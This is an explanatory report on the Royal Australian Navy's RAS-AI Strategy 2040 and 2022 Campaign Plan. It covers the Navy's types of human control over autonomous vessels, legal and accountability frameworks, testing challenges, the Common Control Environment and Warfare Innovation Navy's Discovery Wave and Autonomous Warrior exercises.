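# The Royal Australian Navy's RAS-AI Strategy 2040 and the Warfare Innovation Navy Branch

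## What is the RAS-AI Strategy 2040, and what does it aim to achieve?

The Royal Australian Navy's *RAS-AI Strategy 2040* is a 20-year plan for bringing robotics, autonomous systems and artificial intelligence (RAS-AI) into Australia's fleet. Vice Admiral Michael Noonan, then Chief of Navy, launched it on 6 October 2020, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Chief of Navy launches the RAS AI Strategy 2040*. The strategy covers AI for combat and for the organisation that supports the fleet, such as software that works out when a vessel needs maintenance.

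The Royal Australian Navy released a second document, the *RAS-AI Campaign Plan 2025*, in May 2022. The strategy sets a direction to 2040, and the Campaign Plan is a four-year programme for moving towards it. Rear Admiral Peter Quinn, the Navy's head of capability, launched the plan with Professor Emily Hilder of the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the Defence Department's research organisation. The launch took place during Autonomous Warrior, the Navy's main exercise series for uncrewed systems, according to Navy News' *Writing rules for robots* (2022). Both documents carry the name of Warfare Innovation Navy (WIN), the headquarters branch that leads RAS-AI experiments and deals with industry. The copies on the Navy's website have a 2024 upload date, so they can look newer than they are.

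An uncrewed system is a vehicle or vessel that operates with nobody on board. If it is remotely controlled, a person steers it from somewhere else, and it can do little without that person. An automatic system, such as an autopilot that holds a compass heading, follows pre-set rules, so the same stimulus always produces the same response. An autonomous system receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. For example, an autonomous boat ordered to search a bay picks its own track and steers around a trawler. Autonomous systems respond probabilistically, so their exact behaviour is harder to predict, although engineers can put fixed limits around it.

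The Navy defines artificial intelligence as a collection of technologies for tasks that require thinking when humans do them. One part of it is machine learning, in which a computer uses statistics to find patterns in data without a programmer writing out each rule. In the Navy's example, a system learns to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by using a set that an analyst has already labelled.

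### The strategic background

The strategy followed a change in Australian defence policy three months earlier. The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* (2020), released on 1 July, gave the armed forces three objectives: to shape Australia's strategic environment, deter actions against its interests and respond with credible force when required. The government planned to spend about A$270 billion on new and upgraded capabilities over the following decade.

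In a factsheet on the Update, the Australian Department of Defence dropped the planning assumption that Australia would get ten years' warning of a major conflict. It still called high-intensity war in the Indo-Pacific remote, though less remote than in the past. The change matters for a navy because ships take years to order, build and crew. If the warning may not come, the Navy has to have its equipment ready beforehand or be able to produce it quickly. Noonan wanted the Navy to do both. He sought systems that it could develop, test, deploy and adapt fast, and he wrote that waiting for allies to solve Australia's requirements was not an option.

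### Why Australian conditions come first

Most of the strategy's reasoning starts from geography. Australia's maritime jurisdiction covers more than 10 million square kilometres, an area larger than the continent, and its area of direct security interest takes in over a tenth of the Earth's surface. Many partner navies would consider a trip from an Australian home port to a domestic exercise an expedition. The Navy was buying new frigates and patrol vessels in 2020, but it did not expect them to maintain a presence across all of that water by themselves. In Asian Military Review's *RAN Melds Unmanned Systems Into New Model Navy*, the first of five reasons given by Commander Paul Hornsby, then the Navy's lead for autonomous warfare systems, was that Australia has a great deal to protect and a relatively small population to do it with.

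The price of conventional military equipment rises faster than inflation, so a fleet tends towards fewer and more capable ships, and losing any one of them matters more. The Royal Australian Navy therefore saw uncrewed systems as a more affordable way to add numbers and to spread important functions over many hulls. *Aligning for advantage* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, repeated this reasoning five years later. It calls growth through more crewed platforms cost-prohibitive and identifies the small workforce as a further obstacle. This is good evidence that the problem persists, but weaker evidence for uncrewed systems as the remedy, because ASPI describes large numbers of cheap systems as an opportunity, not as an existing fleet with a known running cost.

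A shortage of sailors is a reason for the Navy to want machines that need fewer of them. But those machines need software engineers and data analysts, who are also in demand in every other industry. The Navy listed competition for such people among the main pressures it would face up to 2040.

The Navy also argued that equipment bought off the shelf from allies, or borrowed from the Army and Air Force, would not always meet its needs. A vehicle built for calm, temperate water may fail in the strong currents of the north or the cold of the Southern Ocean, and after a cyclone or tsunami it would have to work in murky water, among debris and over a seabed that has shifted. Some of Defence's training areas lie beside the Great Barrier Reef, so a vehicle that sinks or leaks there must do as little damage as possible. Another reason was that the Navy wanted to be able to trust the data and algorithms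 inside these systems and to keep them consistent with Australian law.

"Not always" is the right qualifier here, because in 2022 the Navy was experimenting with several American designs as well as the Bluebottle, an Australian uncrewed surface vessel. Defence bought one of the American designs, the 38-foot Devil Ray, shortly before that year's exercise. Navy News reported that the United States, Britain and New Zealand had acquired variants of the same boats. The Navy also wanted to work more easily with allies and even swap vessels with them, which common equipment helps with. There is therefore a trade-off between fitting Australian waters and matching allied fleets, and the strategy calls for both without ranking them.

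### Effects, principles and lines of effort

The Navy's vision consists of five effects, which it abbreviates to 4PC. Force protection means keeping sailors out of danger and giving an enemy fewer valuable targets. Force projection means reaching further and staying longer than crewed ships could alone. Force partnership means integrating with the Army, the Air Force and allied forces. Force potential is about people. AI would sift the growing volume of sensor data so commanders can decide faster and better. Sovereign control means having an Australian-governed way to direct many machines at once.

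The Navy describes these as lasting benefits that should keep growing through 2040 and beyond, and explicitly not as end states. That is honest about a 20-year horizon, but it sets no point for judging whether the Navy has succeeded or failed. Sovereign control is the closest to a testable aim, because once the control system matures, a new vehicle should be able to join the force within days rather than years.

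Six design principles describe how new systems should look:

- User-centred design: controls that sailors find intuitive, with little training time.
- Decision support: less mental load on commanders and operators.
- Joint integration: systems that work with the other services and with allies.
- Evergreening: continual upgrades to hardware and software.
- Made for Australia: equipment that survives local conditions and behaves dependably within known limits.
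- Australian sovereign control: machines under national, human command.

Evergreening has the largest practical consequences. The term comes from the IT industry, where it means upgrading continually instead of occasionally replacing whole systems. The Navy adopted it because it expects any technical lead over a rival to be temporary. A conventional project buys a ship to a fixed specification and refits it years later. Under evergreening, a project would buy a first set of tools and plan from the start how to pay for further research and upgrades. It would also treat vehicles, sensors and software as parts of a larger system, each of which the Navy can change separately, and it would need companies that stay with the Navy for years. The weakness of this approach is that it needs new funds every year to keep its advantage, whereas a finished ship remains useful when budgets tighten.

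Four lines of effort connect the principles to the vision. Each comes with commitments that are more concrete than the vision itself:

- People covers recruitment, training and careers. The Navy undertook to put an introduction to RAS-AI into sailors' initial training as soon as possible.
- Discover covers research. WIN would hold a yearly review with DSTG and others to tell research partners what the Navy needed, under a scheme that included all 37 public universities.
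- Develop covers design and demonstration. The Navy already had a dedicated unit for experiments with uncrewed aircraft, 822X Squadron, and it planned to repeat that approach for other kinds of vehicle. It also planned to hold four Autonomous Warrior events a year from 2021.
- Deliver covers trust, legal duties, upkeep and review. The Navy called for a business unit to manage its data, under a uniformed Chief Data Officer.

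By 2022 the Navy had moved several activities from Develop to Discover, so the same label does not always cover the same work in the two documents.

### What the Navy expected the technology to do

In 2020 the Navy sorted technologies and missions into three horizons: what existing technology could do with some adaptation, what should mature in time for projects already in planning, and what needed significant further development. For teamwork between machines, the first horizon was human oversight, the second was swarming and an "armed wingman", and the third was swarms that adapt fully and understand their commander's intent. Asian Military Review set out the surface and underwater missions under the same three horizons.

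| Horizon, as forecast in 2020 | Surface vessels | Underwater vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Existing technology | Surveillance in permissive waters, minesweeping, search and rescue | Mine countermeasures, oceanography, inspection of hulls and infrastructure |
| Near term | Armed escort, electronic warfare, anti-submarine work, remote-controlled defence against fast attack craft | Long-endurance surveillance, tracking submarines, action against surface vessels |
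| Far term, out to 2040 | Surveillance in hostile waters, minelaying, ground attack, shooting down aircraft and missiles | Rapid strikes on land targets from under water |

Missions for uncrewed aircraft flying from ships included relaying communications, search and rescue, small cargo deliveries, tracking submarines and air defence.

Some of these forecasts have held up well. Surveillance in permissive waters, where nobody is trying to sink or jam the vessel, was a safe prediction, and by mid-2022 the Australian Border Force was using the Bluebottle to watch fisheries. The near-term forecast for long-range underwater vehicles also looks sound. In September 2025 the government announced that it would equip the Navy with Ghost Shark, an extra-large autonomous underwater vehicle that carries payloads over long distances.

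The Navy judged mine countermeasures to be largely within reach of existing technology, and argued more generally that adapting proven components to the sea carried project and commercial risk rather than technical risk. The US Navy's experience counts against that distinction. Its package of uncrewed minehunting and minesweeping equipment for the Littoral Combat Ship, a class of small warship, had significant delays and problems in operational testing, mostly because several complex systems had to work together. In Australia, Defence cancelled SEA 1905, the project that would have supplied autonomous minehunting and survey equipment, under competing funding pressures. The Navy's forecast was much more useful on whether a vehicle could find a mine than on whether a navy could clear a channel.

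The strategy's AI forecasts have dated fastest. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, the Navy put scene understanding and abstraction in the last horizon. As of 2026, commercial AI models do both routinely. Anyone who relies on the 2020 list will underestimate what AI can do, although running such a model reliably on a small boat with limited power and a poor radio link is a separate problem.

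### The workforce problem

In 2020 the Navy admitted that many of the essential skills for using RAS-AI did "not currently exist in the Navy". It expected to need technicians who could look after software-heavy machines much as a network administrator looks after a network, data specialists who also understood naval warfare, and testers who could keep checking systems that continue to learn after delivery. Operators would start with "fly/drive" skills and move on to directing teams of machines. Everyone else, including commanders, would need a basic grasp of autonomous systems. Because the Navy could not keep up every skill itself, companies would house and maintain much of the equipment and play a growing part in analysis for deployed forces.

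Two years later, the Campaign Plan repeated this admission almost word for word, and added that the Navy's workforce system did not adequately match the way maritime warfare was changing. It left most of the remedy to the Workforce Transformation Strategy 2035 and to a "mastery model" for careers. Under that model, the Navy would judge a sailor's success less by rank than by combined mastery of people, a technical trade and the sea.

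The plan sets one numerical target. In 2022 the Navy used an average of four people for each uncrewed platform, and in the short term it wanted one person for every four platforms, so each person would account for sixteen times as many. Reaching that target depends on a common way of controlling vehicles from different makers and on vehicles that need far less attention, because training alone could not achieve it.

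Naval hydrography, the survey of seabeds and coasts, is a fair test of the workforce plan because the Navy named its geospatial branch among those with the most mature career plans for RAS-AI. The branch has since changed a great deal, but not quite as planned. The Navy retired the last of its four Paluma-class survey boats in June 2023 and the survey ship HMAS Melville in August 2024. Small deployable teams now do much of the military work, and they have surveyed beaches and landing zones in Tonga and elsewhere. But they rely mainly on conventional sonar aboard small boats, with only a few REMUS underwater vehicles to explore what autonomy can add. The equipment that should have made them specialists in autonomous survey was part of SEA 1905.

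The old ships left before the new machines arrived, so sailors have had little chance to pick up these skills through what the Navy calls "learning by doing". Relying on industry also reduces their practice. Commercial companies now collect much of the data for Australia's national charts, and they cover ground faster than the Navy's ships did, but uniformed surveyors get no practice from the surveys these companies take on. Pay can also discourage surveyors from working from shore, because they spend fewer days at sea and may lose allowances that build up with sea time, however the mastery model treats technical skill. These problems don't prove that the workforce plan was wrong, but they suggest that a career plan cannot get far ahead of the equipment it prepares people to use.

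### Promises with a date

The Navy promised to review the strategy in 2024, because the field was moving quickly, and to support it with a campaign plan containing milestones, performance indicators and metrics for all four lines of effort.

The Navy partly kept the second promise. The Campaign Plan gives a year-by-year schedule for common control, from definition in 2022 to delivery in 2025, and includes the target of one person for four platforms. But it gives the public no way to measure progress across the four lines. The Navy published a table for grading the maturity of its autonomous systems, but marked it as an illustration and kept the detailed metrics classified. It also classified the forward programme of work, while offering to share activities with partners where possible. The security reasons are obvious, since a list of what a navy's machines cannot yet do would interest an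 adversary. As a result, nobody outside Defence can assess the plan against its own indicators.

No published version of the 2024 review has come to light, and neither has a successor strategy. In August 2026 the Royal Australian Navy's web page on the subject still offered only the 2020 strategy and the four-year Campaign Plan, which had expired. The Navy may have carried out a review internally, but if it did, it has not shared what changed with the companies and universities it asked for help in the strategy.

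## How are autonomous systems meant to stay under human command?

The Royal Australian Navy's approach depends on separating command from control. Command is the lawful authority, which a person holds through rank or appointment, to decide what a force must achieve. Control is coordinating the force to achieve it. In 2020 the Navy reserved command for people but allowed machines to take over much of the control. An officer who orders mines cleared from a harbour channel is exercising command. Deciding which boat searches which strip of the channel is control, and software can do that.

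### Four types of control

The Navy divides control into four types, according to when a person has to act. Take an uncrewed boat that carries a sonar and small explosive charges, and has orders to clear that channel:

- Full human control: a sailor ashore steers the boat by remote link, studies the sonar picture and fires each charge.
- Human in the loop: the boat searches by itself and picks out objects that look like mines, but it cannot fire a charge until a sailor approves.
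- Human on the loop: the boat searches, identifies and destroys by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it in time.
- Human starts the loop: a sailor sets the search area, the time limit and the kind of object to destroy, then launches the boat. Nobody has to act again.

A mine-clearing boat with a human in the loop needs an operator's approval to detonate its charge, so the mine stays intact if the operator falls asleep. With a human on the loop, the boat detonates the charge unless the operator intervenes. A broken radio link also prevents the operator from intervening, so no human controls the boat after starting it unless its designers make it stop when it loses contact.

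The labels also describe a whole system, but a boat may steer itself and still need permission to fire. Neither of the Navy's public documents requires a particular type of control for any task, including the use of weapons.

### Legal commitments

The Navy requires the data and algorithms behind its uncrewed systems to be governable, trusted, assured, lawful and traceable, but it did not define these terms. "Traceable" is the most concrete, because the Campaign Plan equates it with auditing, meaning that somebody should be able to work out afterwards why a machine acted as it did.

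The Navy also pledged not to deploy a weapon system that is incapable of lawful use. This excludes fewer weapons than it seems to, because a navy can use most weapons lawfully somewhere, for example against an enemy warship in empty ocean. It is harder to decide when and where the navy may use them.

The Navy relies on Australia's "system of control" to keep autonomous systems under human command. The government described this system in a 2019 paper for United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. In *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*, Lauren Sanders (2024) explains the idea using the example of a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires, a government has chosen the rifle, testers have checked that it performs lawfully, instructors have taught the soldier its limits, and commanders have set rules for when to shoot. The Australian system arranges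 such checks in nine stages, from the government's strategic priorities to an evaluation after use that feeds back into all the others.

Because control builds up over these stages, a person may not have to approve each strike. Sanders, a former Army legal officer, concludes that a fully autonomous weapon, with suitable design and limits on its use, could comply with the law of war without human intervention after deployment. An attacker must weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and that balance changes with time and place. Designers could, for example, prevent a weapon from striking whenever it cannot assess the balance.

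Sanders considers the system a useful framework, but argues that Australia still had to set the standards, including how reliably an algorithm must recognise a permitted target and which rules of war depend so much on context that a person has to apply them at the time. She also warns that people at each stage may assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later Australian paper, from August 2024, on expert meetings about legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

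The campaign group SafeGround rejects the whole approach. Its *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) argues that people must keep the choice of targets and the decision to attack, and that Australia should rule out fully autonomous weapons. It cites a survey of Australian officer cadets, who were less willing to deploy with autonomous systems when humans had less control over them. Australian diplomats had called a ban premature before the 2019 paper, and they argued in the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility. That is a good reason to expect the Navy to avoid weapons it cannot direct. However, SafeGround also objects to weapons that work as intended and choose the target themselves, which the diplomats' argument does not address.

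The Australian Department of Defence's current policy on military AI, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026), requires each AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for it at its present stage. When a capability moves from purchase into service, Defence must document the transfer of accountability, and officers who delegate a task remain accountable for it. The Accountable Officer must also ensure a suitable form of human control. Anyone developing or buying AI for a weapon must seek early legal advice on whether it needs a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which covers new weapons.

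This partly addresses Sanders's concern about accountability but does less about standards. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, raises the question of what standard applies to a soldier who has only seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's AI tool. According to the article, the two main Australian doctrines on lawful targeting do not answer it. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* raises a related doubt about how the duties of traceability and accountability will work in practice.

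Uncrewed boats also share the water with ferries and yachts. During the 2022 Autonomous Warrior exercise, about 60 experts from Defence, civilian regulators, universities and companies spent two days discussing how to regulate them, Navy News reported. Commodore Darron Kavanagh, WIN's director general, wanted them to challenge interpretations of the rules that assume a vessel has a crew. The international collision regulations, for example, require a lookout by sight and hearing, which is awkward for a boat with nobody aboard. The workshops were the first time all these bodies had met together, and were only a start on the problem.

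### Testing a machine that learns

An ordinary autopilot follows fixed rules, so a test team can check it against a list of inputs, but an autonomous vessel will meet combinations that nobody listed. Even ten conditions, such as sea state, water clarity and tide, with ten settings each, would produce ten billion combinations, which would take about 19,000 years to test at one a minute. The Navy quoted a 2016 US Defense Department study, which concluded that conventional testing cannot check the response to every possible input. The study was concerned with periods of little or no communication, when a vehicle has to behave reliably without help.

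Learning makes the problem harder. In the Navy's aircraft example, an analyst labels the pictures, but the system works out its own cues for telling friend from enemy. It could rely on the background in the pictures rather than the aircraft and still pass every test drawn from the same collection. The Navy attributes this difficulty to "unsupervised" learning, but engineers would call its labelled example supervised learning, and the difficulty arises in both. A system that keeps learning after delivery also changes from the version the testers approved.

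The Navy proposed to automate much of the testing and repeat it after every small change to the software. It also wanted mathematical proofs that a system stays within set limits. Such proofs suit a rule like "never steer outside this area" but help much less with recognising a mine, because nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of what every mine looks like on sonar.

Another proposal, "Min-AI" (short for minimum AI), was to use small machine-learning agents that each do one bounded job, such as planning a route or combining data from several sensors. A narrower job means fewer inputs to test, although interactions between many agents add back some of the complexity. The 2026 policy also covers frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI, and Min-AI offers little help in testing those.

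Changes made in combat are the hardest case, because operators would have the least time to test them and a mistake could do the most harm. The Navy expects that operators may have to alter algorithms while an enemy is trying to undermine them, and then validate the changes quickly enough to trust the system again.

Operators are the last safeguard, and the Navy wants to train them to "trust but verify". An operator who trusts a machine too little may switch off its autonomy and damage it, while too much trust may lead them to accept its mistakes. To help operators judge how far to trust a machine, the Navy planned to build digital twins (virtual copies of working systems) and to pass data back and forth between training and operations.

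### The Common Control Environment

The Navy wants to move from four people per platform to one person for four platforms, and later to one person for a whole swarm, which leaves less time to check each machine's work. An operator supervising four vessels can give each an average of 15 minutes an hour, but one supervising a hundred can give each only 36 seconds. The staffing target therefore pushes the Navy towards letting machines act unless somebody intervenes, although the Navy never presents the target as a choice about human control.

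The Common Control Environment (CCE) was the Royal Australian Navy's plan for making these ratios possible. Manufacturers often supply their own control systems, so a mixed fleet can need separate operators for each make. Under the Campaign Plan, all vehicles would instead share common rules, standards and architecture. A commander would give an order in a language that both people and machines can interpret. A protocol would assign the order to a suitable machine, and a software bridge would translate it for the manufacturer's control system and translate the vehicle's reports on the way back. The Navy also wanted to build the law of armed conflict into the software, to hand vehicles over to allied control systems, and to modify them at sea without foreign restrictions.

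The work covered five areas: governance (the rules), collaboration (getting systems to work together), autonomy (what vehicles do for themselves), commonality (the elements that different classes share) and integration (how closely everything connects).

| Strand | 2022: define | 2023: build | 2024: trial | 2025: deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Scope and requirements | Initial design | Revised design | Start at scale |
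| Collaboration | Levels and requirements | Simulations and limited field demonstrations | Minimum viable product | Start with operational systems |
| Autonomy | Priorities and experiments | Simulations of key features | Integration between systems | Start with operational systems at scale |
| Commonality | Priority elements and experiments | Small demonstrations | Demonstrations with several classes of vehicle | Start at scale with groups of vehicles |
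| Integration | Level and scope | Initial design and simulations | Further development with several vehicles | Start with combat-ready prototypes |

Delivery in 2025 thus meant starting to use the CCE, not finishing it.

There is good evidence that parts of the approach work. Kavanagh told Naval News, in *AUKUS Partners to Develop Common Control System for Drones*, that in 2023 vessels under way had switched between control systems from Australia, the United States and Britain, the three members of the AUKUS security partnership. The Navy was then experimenting with a control system from DSTG. In October 2024 the Royal Navy (2024) reported trials in Australia with 30 autonomous platforms, in which the partners aimed to prove they could control each other's vehicles.

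There is little evidence for the rest. In February 2026, a shared approach to control software and a common baseline for autonomy were still AUKUS goals for the year, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners to turbocharge development of robotic, autonomous systems in 2026* (2026). There appears to be no public announcement that the Navy has delivered the CCE. The AUKUS software is a separate product, so the Navy may be using an unannounced Australian version.

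### Acting without a human in the loop

The Navy insists that people keep responsibility for what its machines decide. But in 2020 it forecast that faster weapons and growing volumes of data would require decisions more quickly than any person or team could make them.

The Campaign Plan doesn't settle who should decide in such a battle, because a missile attack on a ship could fit two of the five ways it describes for people and machines to share a problem. In one, the machine is an "automator" that has nearly all the context, and a person would only slow it down. In the other, the machine is an "evaluator" that checks a person's ideas, which the Navy recommends for complex, fast-moving situations where failure has serious consequences.

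The Navy also wants groups of vehicles to reorganise themselves and recover from losses without humans in the loop. If a group loses contact with the command ship, a larger uncrewed vessel could use AI to redirect smaller ones, for example to keep tracking a suspicious ship.

The Navy says machines will act only within boundaries that a human commander has set beforehand. This is a long-established form of command. A submarine captain out of radio contact also works from earlier orders, but the captain can notice when those orders no longer fit. An uncrewed boat can check limits on area or time against its position and clock. A limit such as "track only hostile vessels" is much harder to assure because it depends on how the boat classifies vessels. Each boat in a group could also stay within its limits while the group leaves a channel unguarded.

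In 2022 the Navy promised that common control would make machines carry out a commander's intent at least as lawfully and ethically as a person would. This was very ambitious for a four-year schedule, since two years earlier the Navy had listed judgement and the understanding of intent among the technologies that needed further research.

The public documents also leave open whether a weapon may fire after it loses contact, and who is accountable for badly drawn boundaries. According to *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026), Defence officials still maintained in August 2026 that commanders stay accountable as autonomy changes how they decide. But a designer, a tester and a commander may all have shaped the same boundary, and the 2026 policy makes each accountable for their own contribution. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* proposes naming decisions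 that Australia will never automate, which would be a partial remedy.

Human command is a most pressing concern under water, where radio hardly works. In July 2026 the Australian Department of Defence was still funding research on this, with A$6.2 million for three companies working on undersea communications and the control of autonomous systems. Ghost Shark, the Navy's extra-large underwater vehicle, will often have to operate out of contact. In a 2022 interview about the vehicle with Breaking Defense, Kavanagh called keeping control of AI "really paramount to defense". TWZ's *This Is Australia’s Testbed For Its Upcoming ‘Ghost Shark’ Unmanned Combat Submarines* summarised his position as limiting AI's part in any lethal action "for now". That phrase is TWZ's, and it specifies neither an end date nor a type of control. In October 2026 the government unveiled payloads for Ghost Shark and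 two other uncrewed vessels in Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026). A payload can be a sensor, but the Navy will need a more exact rule on human control if it arms Ghost Shark.

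## How did the Warfare Innovation branch choose and run its trials?

Warfare Innovation Navy (WIN) was a small branch of Navy Headquarters with a large remit. It answered to Head Navy Capability, the rear admiral who plans the future fleet. In 2021 its director general was a captain, Adam Allica. Rear Admiral Quinn, who was Head Navy Capability in 2022, raised the position to one-star rank (commodore). Commodore Kavanagh led the branch during the 2022 and 2023 exercises, and Commodore Michael Turner had replaced him by 2024. The higher rank probably helped, because the steering group that allocated money to experiments also worked at one-star level.

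DSTG gave the branch scientific leadership and helped it turn naval problems into research questions. The branch had its own Centre for Autonomous Vehicle Experimentation at headquarters in Canberra. Staff there looked after vehicles, checked before each experiment whether different systems could work together, and sent equipment to exercises around the coast.

The branch could show that a system worked, but it relied on others to buy it in quantity. Under the Campaign Plan, the Royal Australian Navy left delivery to its program sponsors (the officers responsible for groups of projects) and to Defence's acquisition agencies. The branch gave them evidence and advice, from the first concept to upgrades of equipment already in service. It could lead the first business case only when an idea was entirely new. The director general sat on the investment board of the Defence Innovation Hub, which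 connected inventors with Defence, but if the Navy used the Hub to seek solutions to a specific problem from the market, a program sponsor paid for the work and for any contract that followed.

### The Discovery Wave

The branch decided what to try through a procedure called the Discovery Wave, which had four phases divided into 12 steps. The Navy intended to repeat it at least once a year.

| Phase | What staff do | Who decides |
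|---|---|---|
| Identify | Collect problems and opportunities, and check whether earlier work already answers them | The director general approves the list and can add or remove items |
| Define | Rewrite each one as a standard problem statement and work out what RAS-AI could contribute | The director general approves, rejects or reinstates statements |
| Prioritise | Propose an order and a way of tackling each problem | The one-star cross-program steering group settles priority, method and money, then the Navy Capability Committee approves the programme |
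| Implement | Run the activities and record the results | A review halfway through confirms priorities and moves resources |

Senior officers, sailors in the fleet, project managers, and researchers or companies with a new technology could all bring problems to the branch. Suppose, for example, that a mine-warfare team reported that, after a cyclone, it could not survey the approach to a muddy, tidal port fast enough to tell whether ships could enter.

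WIN staff first search the branch's records. They find an earlier trial, but it took place in clear water, so the director general allows the problem to proceed. Staff then describe the problem without naming a solution. They could write, "The Navy cannot confirm within two days that a muddy channel is free of mines." Writing "the Navy needs a faster underwater vehicle" would rule out a better sonar or a different search pattern. They also compare the problem with the Navy's architectures, its designs for how vehicles, ships and data links should fit together. This might show that the vehicle collects good pictures but cannot send them to the ship quickly.

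The next check is how soon the problem is likely to be solved and how many projects it affects. If companies will soon solve it anyway, the Navy has little reason to spend money on it, and if a solution is decades away, the benefit is hard to estimate. A problem that holds up five projects should rank above one that holds up a single project. The branch's director for RAS-AI then recommends a tool. The Campaign Plan lists 17, including academic research, simulation, workshops with selected companies and trials at sea.

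In the example, the director recommends testing three vehicles in a tidal port, but the steering group can fund only a simulation. It accepts the simulation because the Navy preferred getting a suitable answer from a cheap tool to getting no answer. The Navy Capability Committee approves the year's programme. Afterwards, the mine-warfare team receives the results and the branch keeps a copy. If the problem remains unsolved, it goes into the next wave.

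The order of these steps is sensible because the Navy has to state a problem before a company offers a product. It is less clear who has authority at each step. In the third step, staff give their list to the director general for approval, but the fourth step describes the same list as approved by the steering group. The halfway review is the responsibility of a body called the "RASAI-CG", an abbreviation that the Navy did not explain. These may be drafting errors, but they concern who can stop a proposal, which a company would want to know before working on one for a year.

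Funding was the harder constraint because the steering group had to find resources from the officers who owned each risk. A problem without an associated project could therefore have a high priority and still get no money. The Navy kept unfunded problems on the list in case money became available at short notice.

### SEA 1905 as the first test case

The Navy chose SEA 1905, its mine-warfare and military survey project, to put the Discovery Wave into practice. SEA 1905 was among the Navy's largest and most complex RAS-AI programmes, and problems that affected it would get priority in the first wave. It also suited continuing experiments because the Navy expected to keep changing the equipment. In the first stage, the Navy would quickly buy proven equipment that fitted in containers and could be used from shore or any available ship, according to Naval News' *What to know about SEA 1905; Australia's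 Future Mine Counter Measures System*. The winning company would then upgrade the equipment and add Australian content, and a second stage would replace the specialist minehunters and survey ships.

Defence stopped the project in April 2024, less than two years after the Navy launched the Campaign Plan. Saab Australia and Exail were the two companies left on the shortlist. Spatial Source's *Navy now has only one hydrographic survey ship* calls the decision a cancellation. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter also called it a cancellation, and complained at the time that three bidders had put in five years of effort and that nobody had given a reason. Naval News' *Australian mine countermeasures approaches minimal viable capability* (2026) calls it a suspension. Rear Admiral Stephen Hughes, by then Head Navy Capability, told Naval News in November 2025 that SEA 1905 was a priority for the early 2030s.

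Hughes attributed the decision to the government's priorities, which put nuclear-powered submarines, frigates and long-range strike ahead of mine warfare. He denied that the Navy was short of money overall and accepted the remaining mine-warfare force as "a risk profile we're willing to take". Only two of six Huon-class minehunters were still in service. The Navy also had an earlier set of deployable equipment, including seven Bluefin underwater vehicles, two uncrewed surface boats and eight SeaFox mine-disposal devices. Hughes planned to spend the savings from retiring the last minehunters on a rolling series of replacements. This would be a form of evergreening, but on a much smaller budget than the Navy had in mind in 2022.

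If the branch kept to its yearly cycle, it should have completed at least one wave before the project stopped. There appears to be no public account of that wave, the mine-warfare problems it addressed or any change it made to SEA 1905, and so no published evidence of whether the process works. Choosing such a large project gave the branch plenty of real problems to work on, but it also made the first test of the method depend on a budget decision unrelated to how well the method worked.

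### Demonstrations, experiments and tests

Press releases about naval trials use "demonstrate", "experiment" and "test" almost interchangeably, but the three provide different kinds of evidence. A demonstration, such as a company's vehicle finding a dummy mine in front of an audience, shows that the vehicle can do this at least once. An experiment checks a hypothesis under controlled conditions, for example by comparing two search patterns over the same seabed. Formal test and evaluation measures a system against a requirement, such as finding nine mines out of ten in a given current, and repeats the runs often enough to trust the result. The Maritime Warfare Centre, not WIN, leads formal testing for the Navy.

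The Navy did not draw these distinctions consistently in its own documents. In 2020 it described Autonomous Warrior as a way to "demonstrate, evaluate and trial" new systems, then wrote in the next sentence that it was "not a trial nor test & evaluation activity". It was meant to help companies and sailors understand each other in realistic conditions. Two years later the Navy classed experimentation as a form of test and evaluation. It also planned to use the Autonomous Warrior name for most Discovery activities, from workshops to trials overseen by official testers, so readers cannot tell from the name alone how much an event could prove.

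The branch's guidelines for experiments allowed them to fail, on the grounds that a disproved hypothesis still adds knowledge. They also called for data good enough to support later testing or, in the best case, to make it unnecessary. Contracts were meant to let successful companies move quickly to the next stage.

### Autonomous Warrior from 2021 to 2023

WIN opened the new series with AW Discovery, a virtual conference where 15 industry groups showed their technology, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2021). An online conference is a cheap way to learn what companies offer during a pandemic, but it cannot show how a vehicle handles ocean swell.

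The next year's exercise was much larger. It ran from 16 to 27 May 2022 in and around Jervis Bay, south of Sydney, and involved about 300 people from 40 organisations in Australia, Britain and the United States, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2022). They operated around 40 systems in simulated missions that included minehunting, surveillance, undersea warfare and force protection. They also tested software that combines reports from several vehicles for a commander. The Navy had last held the exercise on this scale in 2018.

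The Australian Department of Defence's *Navy tests autonomous technologies* (2022) reported that Kavanagh expected industry's experimental proposals to "shape our thinking about how Navy operates" and perhaps to lower the cost of later purchases. That is a reasonable but modest aim for twelve days with about 40 systems, a schedule that probably left little time for the repeated runs that a formal test requires.

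In 2023 the exercise concentrated on undersea warfare. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described two weeks of work on autonomous undersea systems and ideas for using them at Jervis Bay. More than 300 people took part. The US Navy's Unmanned Surface Vessel Division One joined for the first time and brought four vessels, Mariner, Ranger, Seahawk and Sea Hunter, which operated alongside crewed warships. Monford (2023), in *USVDIV-1 Participates Alongside RAN in Autonomous Warrior 2023*, names Kavanagh as the officer conducting the exercise. This is the clearest evidence of the branch's role in any of the large events. Kavanagh valued the American vessels mainly as a chance to practise passing control of a vehicle from one country to another.

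The official accounts of both exercises give the numbers of people, organisations and systems involved, but no results. They leave out how many vehicles completed their missions, how often an operator had to take over, how many radio links failed and whether any machine did better than a crewed ship at the same job. They also don't connect any system to a problem from the Discovery Wave. The Navy has security concerns about publishing results, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their failures private. Without results, however, outsiders cannot tell whether most of the 40 systems worked or only a few.

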